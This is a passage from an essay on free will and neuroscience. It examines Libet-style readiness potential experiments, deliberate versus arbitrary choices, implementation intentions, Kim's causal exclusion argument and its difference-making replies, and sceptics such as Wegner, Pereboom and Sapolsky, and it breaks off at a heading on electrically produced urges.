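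This reply does not help with the scanner, because a scanner cannot detect future events. It can predict Ted's choice only from the present state of his brain and information about how such states develop. If its predictions are always right, the obvious explanation is that the earlier state leads to the choice. The prediction still doesn't force Ted to do anything, but its success is evidence about what produces his choice, whereas God's knowledge need not be.

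The strength of this evidence would depend on the machine's record. If each prediction independently had a probability *e* of being wrong, the probability of *n* correct predictions in a row would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For a thousand predictions, this falls below 5 percent when *e* is more than about 0.003. A thousand successes would therefore be good evidence that the machine's error rate was below about 0.3 percent, but no number of successes could prove that the rate was zero. If the predictions included difficult choices, such a small chance of error would help libertarians no more than Ted's one-in-a-trillion chance of staying on the sofa.

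A machine's failure to predict a person's choices would also be hard to interpret if it had to announce each prediction before she chose, because she could decide to do the opposite. A simple device with two lamps could be wired to light whichever lamp the machine had not named. The device would defeat every prediction without having any freedom, so a person's ability to do the same would not show that she was free.

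The timing of the prediction also matters. Suppose a woman has spent a week comparing two job offers. A machine that examines her brain at the end of the week may predict her choice correctly because she has already made up her mind, which is compatible with anyone's idea of freedom. But suppose the machine examined her brain before she started comparing the offers, and was also given information about everything she would read and hear during the week. If it were always right about choices like hers, that would be strong evidence that only one outcome was possible before she began to deliberate. She presumably thought she could take either job. An incompatibilist would say that she was wrong and that her choice was not free.

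A compatibilist can accept that a machine could perfectly predict which job a woman will take without concluding that her deliberation made no difference. The answer to a long division is fixed before a pupil starts, but she still has to work it out. Similarly, the machine might be right only because the woman was going to compare the offers carefully. To show that her deliberation made no difference, researchers would need evidence that she would have taken the same job even if she had weighed the offers differently, and a perfect record of predictions would not provide it.

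## Arbitrary choices and choices made for reasons

Libet's students had no reason to flick their wrists at one moment rather than another, and most of the button presses in later experiments were just as arbitrary. Step 5 of the argument from Libet's experiment depends on such movements being a fair sample of human action. In *Free Will and Neuroscience*, Mele sets out a sceptical argument that generalises from the movements studied in laboratories to every action that involves moving the body, including signing a petition against the death penalty and proposing marriage.

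### Picking and choosing

In a 1977 article, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. People pick when they are indifferent between the options and choose when they have a reason to prefer one. A shopper who cannot digest dairy chooses oat milk, then picks one of several identical cartons, since it would be pointless to wait for a reason to prefer one.

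*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) explains that Libet studied picking because he thought nothing external should determine a completely free action, and the value of the options usually guides a choice made for reasons. But picking has little to do with moral responsibility, since nobody deserves praise or blame for taking one carton rather than another just like it.

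People also blame one another for acts that are neither arbitrary nor carefully chosen. A man who snaps at his child is not indifferent, but he has not weighed any reasons either. Even if careful and arbitrary choices turn out to differ in the brain, it would remain unclear which his outburst resembles.

### Choosing between charities

Maoz and colleagues compared the two kinds of choice in the same people. They recruited 20 socially active adults in Pasadena and analysed data from 18, after excluding one for a poor EEG signal and another for very slow responses. Participants first rated 50 charities and campaign groups by how much they would like to support each with $1,000. They then saw the causes in pairs and pressed a key with their left or right index finger as soon as they had decided.

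In some blocks, participants pressed a key to choose which organisation might receive $1,000. In others, each organisation might receive $500 whichever key they pressed. The researchers signed a commitment to pay, and lotteries decided which choices would count, so the choices had real consequences. But any single press had only a one in several thousand chance of directing the $1,000, so these choices were not much like choosing a career.

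Participants behaved as if the difference mattered. Choices were "easy" when the two ratings were at least four points apart and "hard" when they were one point apart:

| Type of choice | Average response time | Picked the higher-rated organisation |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 at stake, easy | 2.13 s | 99% |
| $1,000 at stake, hard | 2.52 s | 83% |
| No consequence, easy | 0.98 s | 54% |
| No consequence, hard | 1.00 s | 49% |

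A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary presses, but the average signal before the consequential ones did not differ reliably from zero. It was unclear from the first analysis whether the potential before consequential presses was absent or just small. When the researchers measured the signal against a baseline closer to the movement, the data were about three times as likely if there was no readiness potential before those presses as if there was one. The signal sloped reliably downwards before arbitrary choices in 14 of the 18 people, and before consequential choices in five.

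The consequential choices took more than twice as long as the arbitrary ones, which might have affected the signal. So the researchers compared each person's faster consequential choices, which averaged 1.63 seconds, with their slower arbitrary ones, which averaged 1.40. The difference in the readiness potential remained. The lateralised readiness potential, which reflects preparation to move one particular hand, was the same for both kinds of choice. Participants were therefore preparing similar movements in each case, which makes it hard to treat the ordinary readiness potential as a simple sign of preparing to move.

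### A model with two pairs of accumulators

To explain the result, Maoz and colleagues extended the stochastic accumulator. Their model has a pair of running totals for each kind of choice, one total per option, and the first to reach the threshold determines which key the person presses. The pair for arbitrary choices is in the supplementary motor area. The pair for consequential choices, which settles them by the value of the options, is in an unspecified part of the brain that the researchers call Region X.

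The two pairs work differently under the values that best fitted people's response times and choices. Without noise, a total that starts at zero reaches a threshold *θ* after −ln(1 − *kθ*/*I*)/*k* seconds, where *I* is the push and *k* the leak. For an easy consequential choice, the threshold was 0.3, the leak was 0.52, and the push was 0.23 towards the preferred organisation and 0.06 towards the other. The total for the preferred organisation would reach the threshold after about 2.2 seconds, close to the time people took, and the total for the other would never reach it.

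In the model, the pushes for an easy arbitrary choice were nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise was almost three times as large. Without noise, the two totals would reach the threshold after about 2.0 and 2.7 seconds, but people responded after about one second. Noise in the model therefore makes the response much faster and strongly influences which key the person presses.

The electrode that records the readiness potential sits above the supplementary motor area. During a consequential choice, the totals there keep fluctuating but cannot trigger a movement, so they are at no particular level when Region X triggers one. Averaging them produces only a slight slope. This matches the recordings, but mainly because the researchers assumed that the supplementary motor area does not determine consequential choices. The model shows that two separate mechanisms could produce the result,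 but it does not show whether the brain has them.

### The opposite result

In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition*, Pech, Caspar and colleagues (2025) found that the readiness potential was larger before meaningful choices than before arbitrary ones. They had expected it to be equal or smaller. Maoz worked on this study too.

Fifty participants chose between two options by squeezing a grip in the left or right hand, and their choices filled virtual buckets with paint. Each option combined a balloon and a token, which held different amounts of paint. In the arbitrary condition, full buckets were worth nothing. In the easy condition, participants could earn money from either the balloons or the tokens, and in the hard condition they had to consider both.

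The evidence for a larger readiness potential before rewarded choices than before arbitrary ones was modest. The data were two to four times as likely if the two kinds of choice differed as if they did not, depending on the measure and the comparison. Participants also reported a slightly stronger sense of having willed the rewarded choices, with scores of about 75 out of 100, compared with about 70 for the arbitrary ones.

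Participants squeezed somewhat harder for rewarded choices, although force made no difference to what they earned. Pech and colleagues treat this as a sign of greater volition. The extra force may also explain the larger signal more simply. People may just squeeze harder when they care about a choice, and earlier studies found that the readiness potential grows with the effort a movement takes.

The two experiments differed in other ways. Participants in the later one chose for their own benefit and had to wait at least a second before responding. Someone who decided during that second still had to choose when to squeeze, and that choice may have been arbitrary even when money was at stake. In the charity experiment, people pressed as soon as they had decided. If the readiness potential depends on whether the timing is arbitrary, it should appear before rewarded squeezes, though this alone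 would not make it larger than before unrewarded ones.

In both experiments, however, harder deliberation did not noticeably change the readiness potential. Pech and colleagues also describe two studies that found no significant difference between meaningful and meaningless choices. In one, participants made moral judgements, which some falsely believed courts would use. In the other, some participants played a game where they tried to free a cartoon whale. Neither study used statistics that could show the two kinds of choice were alike, so both may have missed a real difference.

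### Jumping off a bridge

In *To jump or not to jump* (2018), Nann, Cohen and colleagues used a portable EEG system to record the brain activity of two semi-professional cliff divers before bungee jumps from a 192-metre platform near Innsbruck. The men could call off any jump. For comparison, they also jumped from a one-metre block in the laboratory.

In both men, a readiness potential came before the bungee jumps and the low jumps. In one man it began about 1.8 seconds before the movement at either height. In the other it began about 1.3 seconds before the bungee jumps and 1.1 seconds before the low ones, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The study shows that a readiness potential can come before an act that matters a great deal to the person, but it cannot show what is typical, because it had only two jumpers and fewer than 15 usable recordings of each kind of jump per person.

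Whether this conflicts with the charity result depends on what the divers were deciding on the platform. A diver who has already decided to jump only has to choose when, as Libet's students did, and has no reason to prefer one moment to another. Nann and colleagues doubt that divers decide that early, because even experienced jumpers report having to overcome an inner resistance every time. Without knowing when the divers decided to jump, we can't tell whether the potential accompanied that decision or only the choice of when to jump.

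### Free and forced choices

*Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) made a different comparison, between free and forced choices. In a balloon-collecting task, 49 adults chose between two colours on free trials and had to take the only colour shown on forced trials. On both kinds of trial, they pressed the same key with the same finger once they had decided, and indicated the colour only afterwards. This separated deciding on an option from choosing which hand to use.

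Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86. The researchers measured a positive signal over the back of the head that had tracked how people gather visual evidence in earlier experiments. Before both free and forced choices, this signal rose more steeply when people responded faster and reached about the same level just before the key press. A rhythm over the motor cortex behaved similarly. One would expect these patterns if a total builds up to a threshold. Neither signal differed reliably between free and forced choices just before the response.

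No typical readiness potential appeared at the top of the head, where researchers usually measure it, though this may be partly due to the processing used to locate signals more precisely. A related signal over the left motor cortex did build up, but Fong and colleagues think it reflects the late release of a movement, not the process of forming a decision.

This experiment cannot settle the disagreement between the charity and paint studies, because nothing was at stake in either condition. Some participants followed a favourite colour or a plan for the party, so the free trials probably mixed picking with choosing. But the result favours a simpler explanation than two separate mechanisms. In Fong and colleagues' model, a single kind of accumulator produces both arbitrary and reasoned choices, with noise dominating the arbitrary ones and preferences and goals contributing more to the reasoned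 ones. Fong writes in *Doughnuts and decision making* that two people may go through the same neural process and reach the same choice for completely different reasons.

Activity inside the brain may also differ when scalp signals look similar. For *Decoding the neural dynamics of free choice in humans*, Thiery, Saive and colleagues (2020) recorded inside the brains of epilepsy patients who either chose where to look or followed an instruction. High-frequency activity in frontal and parietal areas clearly differed between free and instructed choices.

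### What a missing readiness potential leaves open

In Scientific American, Buccella and Dominik use the charity result to defend free will and describe significant decisions as "quite consciously made". A sceptic can reply that even if the readiness potential is absent before choices that matter, the experiment gives no evidence that people make those choices consciously. Maoz and colleagues did not ask participants when they became aware of deciding, and they say that their study does not show consciousness to be more involved in consequential choices. They also expect such choices to have other precursors in the brain, since otherwise the mind would be acting independently of the brain. Their model includes no assumption about whether the totals in Region X are conscious. An unconscious process could compare the charities, and the person could become aware only of the result.

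Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs (2015) argue in *Conscious Thoughts and the Causation of Behavior* that Libet's findings do nothing to disprove that conscious thought helps cause behaviour. By the same standard, the absence of a readiness potential is not evidence that it does.

But the sceptic cannot treat the result as irrelevant. *Free Intentions*, a blog post about Mele's book *Free*, criticises researchers for counting some results against free will but never counting the opposite results in its favour. If finding a readiness potential before consequential choices would have supported the sceptic's view, failing to find one must count against it, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose someone gives the sceptic's view a 50 percent chance of being right, and thinks a readiness potential has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the view is right and a 50 percent chance if it is wrong. If none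 appears, her confidence in the view should fall to about 44 percent.

### Plans made in advance

Mele has more direct evidence that conscious intentions affect what people do. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, Mele (2018) argues against what he calls scientific epiphenomenalism. Like the modular epiphenomenalism that Nahmias describes, this view holds that a conscious intention and the brain activity underlying it play no part in producing movement. Mele cites research on implementation intentions, which are intentions to do something at a particular time and place or in a particular situation, such as "I will run in the park after work on Tuesday" rather than "I will exercise more."

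*Free Intentions* quotes his account of three experiments. In each, the researchers asked one group to decide when and where they would do something:

| Task | Did it after planning when and where | Did it without such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Breast self-examination within a month | 100% | 53% |
| Vigorous exercise within a week | 91% | 39% |
| Writing a résumé by the end of the day | 80% | 0% |

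The women in the first experiment already wanted to examine themselves, and the plan helped them do it. Forgetting is one reason people don't do what they intend. *Implementation Intentions* (Prestwich et al., 2015) cites a study in which 70 percent of those who failed to carry out an intended breast self-examination said they had forgotten.

These differences are larger than the typical effect. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a review of 94 tests, found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 74 percent of people who make such plans do better than the average person who doesn't make them.

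This evidence has an advantage over brain recordings because the researchers got some people to make plans and found that those people behaved differently, rather than only observing that conscious plans come before actions. Nahmias has also argued that conscious general plans can influence later behaviour, in reply to the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who considers the experience of conscious control an illusion. The philosopher Stephen Morris examines this reply critically.

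One objection is that the instruction to plan may have worked in some other way. For example, the women wrote down their plans and handed them in, which may have made them feel obliged to follow through. The résumé experiment makes it less likely that planning of any kind would be enough, because its comparison group also made a plan, about where and when to eat lunch.

Another objection is that the action may start automatically when the moment comes. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe plans that link an anticipated situation to a response, so the runner may set off on Tuesday without deciding again. Mele can accept this, because he needs only the earlier conscious plan to be one of the causes of the run. Someone who sets an alarm clock helps cause it to ring, even though she is asleep at the time.

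It is harder to rule out that an unconscious process alone caused the behaviour. The researchers varied the instructions, which may have produced both a conscious plan and an unconscious one, with only the unconscious plan affecting behaviour. To test this, they would need a group that formed the same plan without being aware of it. But on the view Mele argues against, the brain activity underlying the conscious plan also has no effect. To defend that view, a sceptic would have to claim that separate unconscious activity with the same content led people to write their résumés. The planning experiments neither rule this out nor provide evidence for it.

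## Whether a cause in the brain displaces the person's reasons

A woman at her desk reaches for a glass of water because she wants a drink. A neuroscientist who had followed every neuron involved could explain the same movement by tracing the firing through the motor cortex to the muscles of her arm, without mentioning what she wanted. It can then look as if her brain moved the arm and she did not. Sam Harris describes his own choice of coffee over tea this way, writing that the choice "was made for me by events in my brain" (quoted in List and Menzies, 2017, *My brain made me do it*).

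The neuroscientist's explanation would rule out the woman's explanation only if a wish and a brain state cannot both cause the same movement.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, gives the best-known argument that they do compete. In a version close to the one List and Menzies discuss, it has four premises:

1. Any physical event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
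2. A person's mental states depend entirely on physical states, so that fixing the physical facts also fixes the mental ones.
3. Mental states are nevertheless different from physical states.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing else at that time is a cause of it, unless the event has two independent causes, as when two assassins shoot the same man at once.

If the woman's wish caused her arm to move, premise 1 implies that the movement also had a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state, N1, on which her wish depended. By premise 3, the wish and N1 are different things. Because the wish depends on N1, this case differs from that of the two assassins, so premise 4 allows either the wish or N1 to be the cause, but not both. The wish cannot be the only cause, since premise 1 requires a physical one, so the cause must be N1. Kim compares the result to two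 successive shadows of a moving car, where the first regularly comes before the second but does not cause it.

List and Menzies turn this into an argument against free will by adding that an action is free only if the person's mental states cause it.

Kim's argument is purely philosophical, and brain recordings cannot strengthen it, since premise 2 already assumes that every mental state depends on a physical one. Premise 1 does have empirical support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes a common defence of it, that physicists have explained many physical events and have never needed a purely mental cause to do so. But this support comes from the record of science as a whole, and one more experiment on button presses adds almost nothing to it. The argument depends most on premise 4, which Kim calls a general metaphysical principle.

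The argument also applies to much more than minds. Nahmias points out that birds consist of quarks, yet nobody concludes that their wings play no part in flight. If only the lowest physical level caused anything, neurons would cause nothing either, because the particles inside them would be the only causes. So a sceptic cannot use this argument to claim that "it was your neurons, not you". Kim's supporters can reply that nobody seriously doubts that wings and desires have effects, and that the problem is to explain how they could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers regard this as the real issue.

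A pilot study by Nahmias suggests how easily readers assume, without being shown it, that brain activity replaces a person's reasons. He gave 152 people a report of an imaginary experiment in which students in a scanner chose between psychology courses. Researchers used the brain activity underlying a student's memories and dislikes to predict her decision with 70 percent accuracy. One group read the report under a headline announcing that free will is an illusion, with a scientist comparing consciousness to a spectator at a play. In that group, 63 percent thought the study gave evidence against free will. Another group read about the same findings under the headline "Neuroscientists Discover How Free Will Works", and only 16 percent thought so. Nahmias acknowledges that some participants may simply have deferred to the scientist. Still, the findings themselves did not show whether the brain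 activity replaced the student's reasons or was her thinking about them.

### Wishes that are brain states

Kim thought that human agency and human knowledge both depend on mental causes. To avoid concluding that wishes do nothing, he gave up premise 3. If the woman's wish on this occasion is N1, they are one cause under two descriptions, so there is no second cause to exclude.

The main difficulty is that different physical states can amount to the same mental state. An octopus in pain is probably in a very different physical state from a person in pain, and even two people's brains differ in many small ways. Philosophers say that each of these states "realises" pain, meaning that for that creature, being in pain consists in being in that state. Wanting a drink therefore cannot be the same thing as N1 in general, because many people want a drink without being in N1.

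Kim replies that each particular wish can still be identical with the state that realises it. He would define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. A wish to drink, for example, might be whatever state typically results from a lack of water and typically leads to looking for water and drinking it. If N1 is that state in the woman now, then N1 is her wish, and a different state may be somebody else's wish. On this view, however, "wanting a drink" no longer names a single natural kind with uniform causal powers, since the states that realise it may work quite differently.

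Others try to preserve mental kinds by distinguishing a property in general from one instance of it, such as the particular redness of one apple. David Robb (2013) defends such a view in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, arguing that every mental property is a physical property. Critics object that the old problem returns in a new form. Even if a wish to move an arm is a brain state, it may move the arm only because it is physical, not because it is a wish.

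A less demanding reply is that the wish and N1 are distinct but do not compete as causes. In the encyclopedia's example, Gus steps on Lilian's toe. Gus and his foot both cause her discomfort, and nobody thinks that only one of them can be the cause. Some philosophers suggest that the causal powers of a mental state are similarly part of the powers of the brain state that realises it. N1 might share with the wish the power to make the woman reach, and also have the power to move her arm along one exact path. Whether this reply works depends on what realisation is, and philosophers have proposed at least six accounts of it.

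Kim makes one exception to his solution. He thinks beliefs and intentions can probably be defined by what they do, but the felt quality of an experience cannot, since two people's states could do the same thing and feel different. So on his view the woman's intention can move her arm, but the way her thirst feels may have no effect. Kim's view gives less support to a sceptic about free will than the exclusion argument might suggest, because acting for a reason depends much more on what people believe and intend than on how their experiences feel.

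### The difference-making reply

List and Menzies keep premise 3 and reject premise 4. They define a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect, which requires two things to be true:

- If the cause were present, the effect would occur.
- If the cause were absent, the effect would not occur.

List and Menzies illustrate the definition with a drug in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. Any dose of 150 milligrams or more cures a certain illness, and smaller doses do nothing. A patient takes exactly 150 milligrams and recovers. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference. Taking exactly 150 did not, because 200 would also have cured him, and neither did taking more than 50, because 100 would have failed.

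The woman's wish can be treated in the same way. Suppose that N1, N2 and N3 are the only brain states that could realise her wish to drink, and that she is actually in N1:

| Change to her brain | Does she want a drink? | Does she reach for the glass? |
|---|---|---|
| No change (N1) | Yes | Yes |
| N2 replaces N1 | Yes | Yes |
| N3 replaces N1 | Yes | Yes |
| None of the three occurs | No | No |

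N1 passes the first test because she reaches whenever it is present. It fails the second because, without N1, she could have been in N2 and still reached. The wish passes both tests. N1 is therefore sufficient for the movement, but the wish is its cause, so premise 4 is false.

Real neurons seem to behave somewhat like this. List and Menzies describe recordings by Richard Andersen's group from a part of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the average firing rates of neurons there to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing can produce the same average rate. Brad Weslake writes in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* that the firing of individual neurons had no further correlation with the monkeys' intentions once the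 average rates were taken into account.

The brain state can also be what makes the difference. Suppose that N1 makes the woman's hand tremble as she reaches, but N2 and N3 do not. Then N1, rather than her wish, makes the difference to the trembling, because she could have had the same wish with a steady hand. List and Menzies hold that whether a mental state or a brain state makes the difference to a particular action is an empirical question. Psychologists can investigate it by checking whether people act when they have the mental state and do not act when they lack it.

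### Objections to the reply

Kim would answer that the kind of causation at issue is production, not difference-making. A cause, on his view, produces its effect, as one billiard ball moves another by hitting it. But a cause can produce an effect that would have happened without it. For example, one sniper may kill a man whom a second sniper would otherwise have shot dead a moment later. Kim takes such cases to show that production is closer to the core idea of a cause, and List and Menzies accept that their simple definition does not cover them.

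List and Menzies reply that Kim never explains what production is. If it only means being sufficient for an effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill causes himself not to become pregnant. Kim presumably means more than this, so the example does not refute him. But a sceptic who relies on neuroscience has a particular reason not to appeal to production. Experimenters look for causes by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes, which identifies difference-makers. The sceptic would need a further argument to show that they have found a producer, and that a wish is never one.

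Weslake objects that whether N1 fails the second test depends on what would have happened in the woman's brain without it. If she would have been in N2, she would still have reached, and N1 fails. But if she would not have wanted a drink at all, she would not have reached, and N1 passes the test too. The story fits both possibilities, and Weslake thinks that people's judgements about the cause would be the same either way. If so, those judgements cannot depend on the test that List and Menzies use.

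Weslake also objects that if the wish is the cause and N1 is not, as List and Menzies hold, then the movement of an arm, which is a physical event, may have no physical cause. List and Menzies can say that the movement still has a sufficient physical condition. Weslake replies that the evidence for sufficient physical conditions seems to be equally good evidence for physical causes. He would count both N1 and the wish as causes, and say that the wish merely gives the better explanation.

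There may still be a physical difference-maker. The woman's brain is in N1, N2 or N3 exactly when she wants a drink, so the broader state of being in any one of the three passes both tests if her wish does. In the monkeys, the average firing rate is also a physical property, and it looks very much like what the intention consists in. A sceptic who says that the firing rate, not the intention, made the monkey reach would therefore need some other reason to treat the two as competing causes.

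These objections weaken the claim that the wish excludes the brain state as a cause, but they do not revive the claim that the brain state excludes the wish. Weslake rejects Kim's exclusion principle as firmly as List and Menzies do. Lawrence Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, also thinks that List and Menzies rely too heavily on whether an effect depends on how the mental state is realised, but he agrees with them that Kim's argument requires a contentious idea of causation. Helen Beebee is fairly confident that some defence of mental causes succeeds, and says she would bet on James Woodward's version of difference-making.

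Even fully refuting Kim's exclusion argument would leave much of the sceptics' case unanswered. His argument concerns a mental state and the brain state that realises it at the same moment, whereas Libet's claim concerns earlier brain activity, which supposedly starts the movement before any conscious intention exists. A wish could also influence action without being conscious. Finding out whether conscious intentions contribute to action requires studying how people actually come to act.

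### Wegner and the feeling of doing something

Daniel Wegner argued in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that people infer that their intentions cause their actions, rather than observing this directly. People feel that they willed an action when a thought about it comes just before it, fits it, and has no obvious rival as its cause. This inference can go wrong in two ways. People at a séance may push a table while sincerely believing that a spirit is moving it, and people can also feel responsible for movements they did not make.

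Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tried to produce the second mistake in a 1999 experiment. A participant and a confederate of the experimenters together moved a cursor over a screen of small pictures, stopping every so often, while the participant heard words through headphones. On some trials the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop at a particular picture, such as a swan. Participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they had heard "swan" a few seconds before it than if they had heard the word half a minute before or just afterwards.

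This is good evidence that the feeling of having intended something can be mistaken. It does not show that intentions have no effect on what people do, because the participants had not formed an effective intention to stop at the swan. A doctor also has to infer what caused a patient's fever, and she is sometimes wrong, but fevers still have causes and she often identifies them. Nahmias reads Wegner's evidence similarly. He accepts that people can be wrong about whether their intentions influenced their actions, and that unconscious processes influence people more than they expect, but he denies that this supports a general conclusion about conscious intentions.

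Wegner compared the experience of will to a ship's compass, which shows the heading but does not steer. The comparison supports his view less than it seems to, because the helmsman reads the compass and changes course. If people use their sense of what they have done to decide what to do next, that sense affects their later behaviour even when it comes after the act.

Findings in social psychology are a more direct threat than Wegner's experiment to the idea that people act for their own reasons. Nahmias describes research suggesting that whether someone helps a stranger depends less on the stranger's need than on the number of bystanders, the noise level, and whether the potential helper is in a hurry. Few people would accept noise as a good reason for walking past. Someone who walks past because of the noise and then explains that the stranger seemed to be managing is inventing a reason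 that had little to do with their behaviour. Nahmias thinks nobody would act freely if everyone always behaved like this. He takes the existing research to show that people act less often than they suppose on reasons they would accept, which would reduce their freedom but not eliminate it.

### What would show that conscious intentions are idle

Nahmias grants the sceptics that people would lack free will if modular epiphenomenalism were true of everything they did. Compatibilists and libertarians can agree on this. Nahmias quotes Robert Kane's remark that if conscious willing is illusory, "all accounts of free will go down, compatibilist and incompatibilist".

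To show that a conscious intention has no effect on what a person does, researchers would have to intervene in the brain. They would need to identify the brain activity that constitutes the intention, as opposed to activity that merely accompanies it, and then suppress or alter only the former. Suppose a woman has decided to order tea, and the researchers change her conscious intention to one of ordering coffee. If she still orders tea, and is surprised to hear herself do it, her conscious intention probably had no effect on what she ordered on that occasion.

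One such result would not be enough. Researchers would also need to find it for intentions formed days in advance and for carefully considered choices. They would have to rule out a backup process too. A hospital's lights may stay on when the mains supply fails because a generator takes over, but the mains normally powers them. An unconscious process might likewise produce the order of tea only when the conscious intention is missing. To exclude this, researchers would need to show that the activity underlying intentions does not affect the systems that control movement even when that activity is undisturbed.

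No existing experiment comes close to showing that a cause in the brain displaces the person's reasons. Studies in the tradition of Libet record brain activity without altering it, so they cannot distinguish an early signal that bypasses the intention from one that contributes to it. The long lead times in the fMRI studies do not settle the question either. Nahmias points out that activity seven seconds before a button press cannot guarantee the press, because the experimenter could tell the participant in the meantime not to press anything for ten seconds, and she would be able to comply. Whatever happens in her brain when she understands the instruction can still change what she does.

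He also thinks it would be surprising if conscious deliberation had no effects, since the brain activity behind it uses a lot of energy. This is only a plausibility argument, because evolution can preserve energy-intensive by-products, and the activity might be useful for something other than controlling behaviour.

In *Conscious will, reason-responsiveness, and moral responsibility*, Markus Schlosser argues that people could be responsible for their actions even if experiments showed that awareness of an intention just before a movement always comes too late to affect it. On his view, a driver can brake freely for a dog before she has consciously decided to. He suggests that responsibility requires at most the ability to exercise conscious control at the time, so a driver who causes an accident by forgetting to indicate can still be to blame. Evidence that most actions run automatically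 doesn't show that people lack this ability, though evidence that conscious control never works would.

It can be hard to agree on what counts as a conscious contribution, even in ordinary conversation. People rarely choose each word before saying it. The psychologist John Bargh concludes that turning a vague thought into a complete sentence requires neither consciousness nor free will. Nahmias regards fluent conversation as a model case of free action, because what people say usually matches what they consciously meant, and they can stop and correct themselves. Both agree that the sentence forms unconsciously. The useful test would be whether the speaker would have said something else if her vague thought had been different.

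### Sceptics who accept that intentions cause actions

Derk Pereboom, Gregg Caruso and Robert Sapolsky would still deny that anyone deserves blame even if all these experiments supported a role for conscious intentions. They raise the old incompatibilist objection that nobody is the ultimate source of their own intentions, and they think it holds whether or not determinism is true.

Pereboom's best-known argument for this view, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), uses four stories about Professor Plum, who murders someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish before he was old enough to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In all four stories, Plum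 acts on his own desires and can adjust his behaviour in response to reasons. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not to blame in the first story, and that no difference between one story and the next is enough to make him blameworthy.

Nahmias's reply to the case of Mr Puppet, that the manipulator's intentions make the difference, applies here too. Pereboom answers that a machine formed by accident could have the same effects on Plum, and Plum would seem no more to blame. Compatibilists may do better to question the first step. Someone whose reasoning depends on outside interference at every moment arguably has no settled capacity to reason, whereas the man in the second story does.

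The neuroscientists in these stories are imaginary, and the argument does not depend on any finding about real brains. Nahmias observes that the demand for an ultimate source would be just as hard to meet if determinism were false, so science contributes to this argument only by making the causes of behaviour more vivid. Pereboom gives science a limited role. He allows that people would be free in the required sense if they could cause their choices as agents, without earlier events determining those choices. But he doubts that they can. His objection, which comes mostly from physics, is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if their free choices always matched the probabilities that physical laws assign to their bodily movements.

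Sapolsky relies much more on biology. In *Determined* (2023), he traces an act back from the brain activity seconds before it to hormones, adolescence, childhood, life in the womb, genes and culture. He considers the dispute over Libet's timing largely irrelevant because it does not address where the intention came from. The research he describes is good evidence that things people never chose strongly influence them. It is weaker evidence that these things together leave only one possible outcome, because each study typically finds that a factor makes some behaviour more likely, and many people exposed to the same factor behave differently. Sapolsky expects this gap to close as researchers combine more factors. Even if it does, he still needs the philosophical premise that nobody deserves blame for an act whose causes go back to things beyond their control.

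Caruso and Pereboom accept that society would still have to deal with dangerous people. They compare detaining a violent offender to quarantining someone with an infectious disease, who need not have done anything to deserve it.

Nahmias rejects the premise that all three sceptics share. He says they assume that a person can act freely only if she was already free in doing whatever brought the act about. No one with a first choice could meet this condition. People also develop many abilities that they at first lack. A good swimmer was once a child who could not swim, and the capacity to weigh reasons and act on them could develop in the same way.

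A sceptic can accept all this about the capacity for self-control and still ask why someone who happened to develop it badly should deserve to suffer. Brain research may eventually explain in detail how children acquire this capacity and why some acquire less of it. That explanation would not settle whether a child can later deserve blame for how she uses her self-control, because both sides already agree that she did not choose what caused it.

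## What brain data can show about a person's control

Someone who believes that people are generally free may still doubt that a particular man could have stopped himself. Brain data bear more directly on this doubt, because researchers can compare him with other people, or with himself at another time. At the end of her 2006 article, Roskies suggests that control, rather than freedom, may connect people's decisions and actions to moral responsibility. By control she means the proper functioning of a system, not the ability to do otherwise. Researchers would have to work out what counts as proper functioning for each kind of system. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room if it turns the heating on when the room gets cold, whether or not determinism is true.

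Even incompatibilists need to distinguish a man whose arm jerks during a seizure from a man who throws a punch, though they will reply that a brain can function properly in a world where nobody is free. Deciding what counts as proper function is a harder problem. A heart functions properly if it pumps enough blood to keep the body healthy, but there is no equally obvious standard for how much self-restraint a brain should produce.

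The proposal also limits Roskies's claim that neuroscience cannot undermine the ordinary notion of freedom, because if neuroscientists can discover what self-control requires, they can also discover that someone lacks it.

### Three capacities

At least three capacities contribute to this kind of control. The first is the ability to respond to reasons. *The 'intelligent' Capacitarian approach to responsible agency* describes the standard compatibilist view that people are fit to be held responsible to the extent that they can understand moral reasons and be motivated by them. A person may understand a reason but be unable to act on it, like a gambler who knows why she should go home but can't leave the table.

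Another form of control is inhibiting an impulse. Shepherd describes a 2014 experiment in which Han-Gue Jo and colleagues asked an expert meditator to notice when an urge to flex his wrist appeared and then wait as long as possible before flexing. The readiness potential came before the urge as usual, but he waited up to three seconds before flexing. This was one highly trained person resisting an urge that meant nothing to him, so it is weak evidence of how well other people can resist a craving.

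People also need to form plans and keep to them. A woman who has resolved not to drink at a wedding does not reconsider every time a waiter passes. A person can have one of these capacities without the other. A swindler, for example, may keep to a plan for years while ignoring every moral reason against it.

### Producing an urge with an electric current

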